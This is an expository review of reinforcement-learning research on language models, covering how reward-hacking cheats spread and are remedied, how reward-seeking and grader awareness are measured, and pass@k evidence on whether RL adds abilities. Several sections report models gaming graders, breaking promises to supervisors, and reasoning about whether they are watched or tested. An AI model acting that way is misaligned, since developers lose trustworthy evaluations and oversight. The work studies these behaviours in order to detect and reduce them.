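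The training set had only 146 examples, and most of the passages that one of the researchers reread looked innocent. The training also used imitation, without a reward. But some reinforcement-learning methods have a similar structure. *Beacon*, for instance, removes its hints before the update, so anything a hint adds to the reasoning besides the solution also becomes part of the model's ordinary behaviour. Changing the prompt between sampling and updating could also be useful in the other direction, by sampling with a prompt that discourages cheating and updating with one that permits it.

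### Training on good conduct

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to influence a model's general conduct by adding a little extra material to an ordinary training run. They wrote fifteen descriptions of beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model turn them into difficult conversations in twelve fields. In one, the user asks for a plan to update the firmware of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good answer. For the robot request, these include a way to stop the update and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

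These conversations made up 5% of the training data. A second model received the same amount of training on standard data alone. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its improvements were statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and its declines were significant on three.

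The researchers also ran a version in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations. That model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including one of reward hacking in code. The reward-hacking improvement can't have come from practice on programming tasks with loopholes, because the extra data had none.

This is encouraging for the claim about steering reasons. The standard data kept its rewards, so the model could still reach high scores there, yet it ended up less inclined to cheat. When Jagadeesh and colleagues later fine-tuned both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the one with the trait training lost less of its good behaviour. They say they have not yet isolated the sources of this persistence.

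But the added conversations rewarded actions, such as retracting an unsupported medical claim. They may have changed the model's reasons, or just taught it a wide range of good habits. The essay on motivations acknowledges that none of the evidence it cites cleanly separates the effect of steering reasons from that of steering actions, or from related mechanisms such as inoculation. To separate them, an experiment would need two sets of rollouts with the same actions and rewards but different reasons, both sampled by the policy during reinforcement learning.

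A less welcome possibility is that the model has become better at guessing what an evaluator wants to see. That would improve its results on many alignment evaluations at once, regardless of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Does reinforcement learning make models seek approval?

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that sees how to cheat on a programming task but solves it properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. This model is reward-seeking but does not reward hack. A simple game-playing program that circles endlessly to collect points is reward hacking without reward-seeking, since it has no concept of a grader. The difference matters because the first model may cheat once it concludes that nobody is checking.

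Its behaviour under supervision looks the same as that of a model that wants to do what the user asked. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader favours one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, favours the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences exchanged. If $R$ is the frequency of a behaviour $f$ in each copy, the measure is

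$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{logit}\, R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where $\text{logit}\,R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$. The other authority always disagrees with the grader. In early trials without this conflict, models took any authority's preference as a clue to what everyone wanted, and the measure could not show whom they were trying to please.

Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the test to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the job without that tool.

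| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | $\Delta_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the checkpoints also followed the grader more as training went on when choices had no moral content, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Their preferences between two authorities that were not graders changed much less, so they had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

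Two checks suggest that the method measures what it should. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known authority, and on short programming tasks the test identified the right authority each time. They also tested an open model before and after another group trained it to reward-hack, and the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that a second reward hacker, built on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less. The people who trained that model to hack had already judged that it learned the behaviour less thoroughly.

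But the trend does not seem to require learning to cheat. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), researchers at OpenAI found that o3's written reasoning referred more and more often to how the environment might be graded or monitored during the same stage of training. On alignment evaluations, which were not part of the training, the share of samples remarking that the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare, and they found no sign of emergent misalignment in a subset of Anthropic's tests. Thinking about the grader may help with so many tasks that training reinforces it even when the checks are sound.

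However, vigji failed to replicate the result on Olmo 3. The Olmo developers publish checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, so anyone can examine the comparison, which is not true of o3. The two models differ in size, tasks and amount of training, any of which could explain the different results. Olmo may also have rarely reasoned about graders before reinforcement learning, in which case sampling would have produced little of this reasoning to reinforce. Counting how often it appears in both models' rollouts would test this explanation.

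The o3 checkpoints came from before safety training, so they are not the model that people used. Højmark and colleagues limit their claim of reward-seeking to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that a difference between the invented documents made one authority more persuasive. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents also made the model break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies removes most of this effect, but the effect still changes the individual percentages.

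Meinke, who also co-wrote the o3 study, writes that models now become reward-seeking fairly consistently. That may be true of the leading companies' models. Højmark and colleagues point to Anthropic's report that a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. The result on Olmo is a reason not to assume that every model trained with reinforcement learning becomes reward-seeking, and the test is practical to run on each one.

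### What to do about a cheat

A developer who finds a cheat in the rollouts should fix the task first. Correcting a faulty test or closing a loophole removes the reward that made the cheat spread, and it is the only remedy that also scores honest attempts fairly. The cheat then declines by the same rule that governed its growth, and the decline slows as the cheat becomes rarer, because the cheat is penalised only when the model samples it. If it falls from 50% to 10% of rollouts in 10 steps, it takes about 70 more steps to reach 1% and about 680 more to reach 0.1%. The developer should also search the other tasks for similar loopholes, since the model is now more likely to find them.

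If the developer can't fix the task, the next option is to stop rewarding the rollouts that cheat. Suppose a monitor recognises 95% of them. If the developer drops these from the update, they have no effect on training, and the 5% that the monitor misses still make cheating more common. Giving the recognised cheats a score of zero works better, because cheating then earns an average reward of 0.05, well below that of honest attempts that succeed 80% of the time. Cheating still earns more than honest work on tasks that no honest attempt can solve, so the developer also has to remove those tasks. Both methods favour the kinds of cheating that the monitor fails to recognise.

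Filtering may also leave behind a tendency that no single rollout shows clearly. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that removing undesirable examples from supervised fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly. For two unwanted behaviours in a Gemini model, replacing the answers to some small sets of prompts with another model's answers removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts did not. These experiments involved no reinforcement learning, but together with the finding that honest answers taught cheating, they are a good reason to measure the rate of cheating again after filtering.

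Changing the prompt is the third choice. It suits runs with too many tasks to inspect and cheats too varied to detect, but the model will keep cheating in training. Because results on inoculation conflict, a developer should first try the changed prompt on a short branch of the run and compare that branch with an unmodified one on tasks unlike those in training.

If the cheat has already spread widely, or the model has begun to misbehave elsewhere, returning to an earlier checkpoint is safer than trying to train the cheat out. In one of the Olmo runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero after the model had learned to cheat, and with further training the model learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. The checkpoint should come from before the cheat began to spread, which can be hundreds of steps before anyone noticed it. Developers can search backwards through stored rollouts for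 the first examples. They then have to repair the task before resuming, because a cheat at its original frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of reappearing within 100 steps.

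## Judging what a finished run has taught

When a run ends with a higher score and no sign of cheating, the developer still doesn't know what the model has learned. It may now solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only succeed more often on problems it could already solve. It may also have lost solutions it once had, which an average score can hide.

Suppose a test has two problems and the starting model solves each 10% of the time. After training, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

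| | First problem | Second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Pass@1 more than quadruples, although the model has gained no new ability. It has become reliable on one problem and no longer solves the other. The trained model still leads by 50% to 47% with six samples per problem, but the starting model leads with seven or more.

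If training had added a new ability, the starting model would rarely succeed even with many samples. For example, if it solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and the trained model solves it half the time, the starting model's pass@64 is only 0.06%. But the softmax function gives every text some probability, so whether an ability counts as new always depends on the number of samples. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@256 of 2.5% and a pass@8192 of 56%, so researchers who draw different numbers of samples could reasonably disagree about whether it could already solve the problem.

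### Starting models ahead at large k

The dispute over which of these changes reinforcement learning produces largely began with Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they drew up to 1,024 answers per problem.

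The trained models did better with one answer per problem, but the starting models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of answers. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 answers per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

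Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run of Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held back for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
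| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain on unseen problems and only slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The next 300 steps added 16.4 points of pass@1 on the training problems but only 3.2 on the unseen ones, while pass@256 on the unseen problems fell by 4.4. A developer who watched only the training score would have kept training. This loss is not inevitable, since three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended with pass@256 on the unseen problems level with or slightly above the starting model's.

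Lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the starting model still scored higher. A model of similar size trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its own starting model at every $k$, so a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to solve a wider range of problems from a stronger teacher.

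Their stronger claim is that every line of reasoning in the trained model already existed in the starting model. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text on average. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the starting model, but the test covered only two problems, and an average can hide a few decisive tokens with very low probability. In a 1,000-token answer where every token has a probability of 90%, perplexity is 1.11. Lowering ten of those probabilities to 1% raises perplexity only to 1.16, although the chance of sampling all ten tokens falls to $10^{-20}$.

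### Longer training and the questions it loses

One reply was that such runs were too short and too narrow. ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, using dynamic sampling, a higher upper clipping bound and a KL penalty with a periodically reset reference model. Its developers reported new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a group that included four of ProRL's developers, compared this and other trained models with their starting models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it and as lost if only the starting model did, usually with more than 1,000 samples per question and sometimes as many as 16,384.

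| Trained model | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 83 | 104 |

Some of these changes are sampling noise. If a model solves a question in half of all such tests, comparing the model with itself would show that question as gained or lost half the time. But noise should produce about as many gains as losses. The surplus of losses for ProRL is far too large to be chance, while chance could explain the surplus for Phi-4 and OLMo 2.

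ProRL made real gains on some tasks. It stayed ahead of the starting model on three kinds of puzzle, including a hard version of graph colouring, at the largest number of samples tried. Of its 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics. On another graph-colouring task, it raised single-answer accuracy from 12% to 96%, but it and the starting model both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts, so training had made an existing ability reliable. On a leg-counting puzzle, it improved accuracy from 4% to 28% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it reached only 30%, while the starting model reached 40%.

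Training for more steps does not help by itself. Wu and colleagues followed a *DAPO* run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 at step 30, but had gained only 5 and lost 61 at step 300. On two harder tests, it gained more than it lost for a while and then finished below its starting point. This run and ProRL differ in recipe as well as length, so comparing them does not show which part of ProRL's recipe produced its new successes.

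### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A large $k$ also gives a model many chances to guess the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a solution as a success only if its answer was correct and its reasoning sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its *DAPO*-trained version and had a smaller model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, check each solution several times. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to $k = 1{,}024$. The difference was small on two easier tests, and training did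 not improve the score on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues' explanation amounts to trait hitchhiking, since sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose 20% of rollouts reason soundly and 90% of these are right, compared with 10% of the rest. Under GRPO, sound rollouts then have an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. By step 180 of their own run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, so little pressure toward sound reasoning remained on them. A substantial share of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning.

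This objection weakens the evidence for the crossover on AIME, but not elsewhere. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a program that passes a thorough set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. They also read solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six, but that is too few problems to settle the matter. The automatic checker's errors also matter more at large $k$. If 5% of a model's answers are right for bad reasons and the checker wrongly accepts 2% of those, the model again has a 64% chance of a false success in 1,024 attempts.

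### Learning to combine skills

Experiments with invented tasks avoid leaked problems and most lucky guesses, because the researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that transform text strings. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned combinations it had not trained on, including chains of more than two functions. This skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training on the same data with next-token prediction produced neither the new combinations nor the transfer to another task.

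Yuan and colleagues report in their summary that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but left it unable to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but still failed when a problem needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

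*OMEGA* and the string experiment differ mostly in what the models practised, although the first looks like evidence against new abilities and the second like evidence for them. Later work supports this reading. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after training on pairs and 40.3% after training on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practising the separate skills may not improve performance on combined tasks.

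*Select and Improve* contradicts the string experiment more directly. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with disguised numbers. If the supervised examples included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part. One possible reason is that the model almost never sampled a complete correct chain, as in Qu's experiments on warm starts. The string experiment shows that starting with simple combinations can be enough. Varying only the length of the first chains would test this explanation.

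In the same arithmetic task, a model's score rose sharply without the model learning a new method. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others for the unknown starting number. A model that had seen examples of working both forwards and backwards at first chose between the two methods more or less at random. During reinforcement learning, it learned to match the method to the problem, mostly within about 40 training steps. This and more accurate execution raised its score on longer problems from 47.0% to 95.7%. A model that had learned only the forward method did not develop the backward one, and its score rose only from 57.0% to 58.3%.

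In other controlled studies, models do learn solutions that the starting model could not practically reach. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model first learned individual rules for rewriting symbols, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result. Afterwards it solved held-out problems that the starting model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers instead improved performance faster at first, but the gains then levelled off. So reinforcement learning can combine known steps into new solutions, though none of these experiments shows it creating the steps themselves.

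### Evidence from chess

Nobody can list everything an ordinary language model learned in pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a July 2026 study from Pavel Izmailov's group. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied GRPO to puzzles in which each position has one best move. The reward was 1 only if the model found every move.

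Pass@1 rose throughout. Pass@16 rose for the smallest model tested with reinforcement learning (20 million parameters), but for larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. For those larger models, extra pretraining often improved pass@16 more than the same amount of computation used for reinforcement learning.

The researchers then tested whether training had simply *sharpened* the model's choices, meaning that it raised every move's probability to the same power and rescaled:

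$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the position, $a$ a move, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the policy before reinforcement learning. With $\alpha = 2$, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. Sharpening of this kind makes the most likely move more likely but can't change the order, so a move ranked fifth stays fifth. The formula fitted the chess models only moderately well, and the best $\alpha$ varied widely between positions.

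On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it promoted some correct moves from below 5% into the model's top three. It also reinforced wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 barely changed.

A model can already find a move with a probability just under 5%, since 16 samples have a better than even chance of including it. The novelty comes from combining several such moves. If a puzzle needs three moves and the model finds each with a probability of 4%, it solves the puzzle about once in 15,600 attempts. Raising each probability to 80% raises the success rate to 51%. The same training run can therefore look like it made familiar moves more likely or like it taught a new ability, depending on whether one examines single moves or whole puzzles.

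Shen and colleagues repeated part of the work with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. As in chess, longer pretraining led to faster improvement during reinforcement learning and higher scores after it. They measured only pass@1 with this model, so the evidence for the finding about promoted and wrong moves comes only from chess.

### A few decisive tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two versions trained with reinforcement learning. The distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions in the DAPO model's answers, and at over 98% in those of SimpleRL, which was trained more cautiously. Where the distributions differed, training had mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already candidates. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distributions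 at many more positions.

To test whether these few changes mattered, the researchers had the starting model write answers but replaced its token choices with SimpleRL's where the two models disagreed strongly. Fewer than 40 effective replacements per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from about 8% to about 25%, matching SimpleRL. Putting fewer than 30 of the starting model's choices into SimpleRL's answers lowered accuracy to about 8%.

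These results explain how a model can improve greatly while most of its text stays the same. They are weaker evidence that the model had the ability before training, because the trained model had to indicate where to intervene and what to write, and training supplied that knowledge. A new proof can also consist entirely of familiar tokens, just as the chess solutions consisted of moves already among the model's candidates.

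### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of tasks. Starting models already solve most standard mathematics problems within a few hundred attempts, so tests on those problems can show large losses but only small gains. Yuan and colleagues argue that the crossover appears only where the starting model already does well. That claim is too strong, given the losses on the leg-counting puzzle, but it fits ProRL's results, where the new successes are mostly outside mathematics.

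The amount of training explains some of the remaining differences in results. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, range had fallen by less than one point after 150 steps and by more than five after 450. Results also depend on whether training includes tasks that combine skills, and training longer on separate skills does not replace those tasks.

The dispute about AIME comes from using different measures. At large $k$, the trained model falls behind the base model if only the final answer counts, but stays ahead if the reasoning counts too. Much of the argument over the word "new" also comes from differences in measurement, since what counts as new depends on the number of samples and on whether the researcher looks at steps or whole solutions.

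Researchers still disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills without any demonstration, and it is unclear whether the gains can be had without the losses. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, supervised fine-tuning kept or widened the range on all six tests, while DAPO narrowed it on four. With one answer per question, though, DAPO was ahead on several tests, including Minerva, where it scored 40.8% to 36.0%. The models in all these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to how large the effects are in the biggest current runs.

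### An acceptance test

Developers have to decide whether to keep a trained model before this dispute is settled. Four measurements cover most of what matters, and developers should repeat each one on the starting model under the same conditions.

One test compares the pass@1 and pass@k of the starting and trained models on unseen tasks. It should use hundreds of tasks newer than the model's pretraining data, including some of kinds that training did not include. The developer draws perhaps 256 answers per task from each model and sorts the tasks into kept, gained, lost and never solved. A second set of answers from the starting model shows how many apparent gains and losses are noise. The test misses solutions much rarer than one in 256, and it counts lucky answers as successes unless someone checks the reasoning.

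**Distinct strategies.** Pass@k can stay level while a model drops all but one of its methods. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, the number game from the earlier experiments on useful habits. It represented each solution as a tree of operations and tracked the success rate for each tree shape. The model learned to solve problems with more numbers and with shapes it had not trained on, but remained unreliable on one lopsided family of shapes. For other tasks, a person or a classifier can group correct solutions by method. Comparisons of method counts should use equal numbers of correct solutions, since 200 will usually contain more methods than 20. Any such count misses differences that the categories ignore and may treat a new method as a variant of an old one.

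Repeating the run with different random seeds shows whether a result depends on luck. Three runs are a common choice, but if a bad outcome occurs in one run out of five, three runs have a 51% chance of missing it. If full repeats cost too much, the developer can restart several short branches from an early checkpoint, though this may miss whatever happened before the checkpoint. All the runs share the same starting model, tasks and grader, so a fault in any of these affects every run and can remain even when the seeds agree closely.

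**Unrewarded traits** should be measured before and after the run, including answer length, agreement with a user who is wrong, false claims of success, and reasoning about the grader. The prompts should include ordinary conversations as well as training tasks, because Beam asked needless questions in settings where nobody had rewarded them. This measurement misses rare traits, traits nobody thought to list, and behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue or when the model takes the situation to be real.

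The results can favour different models for different uses. A chatbot gives one answer, so it needs a high pass@1, and the trained model from the two-problem example would be the better choice. A system that generates many proofs and checks them by computer would do better with the starting model. It could also draw 32 samples from each model instead of 64 from one, and would then solve an average of 98% of the two problems. The developer therefore has good reason to keep the starting model's checkpoint.
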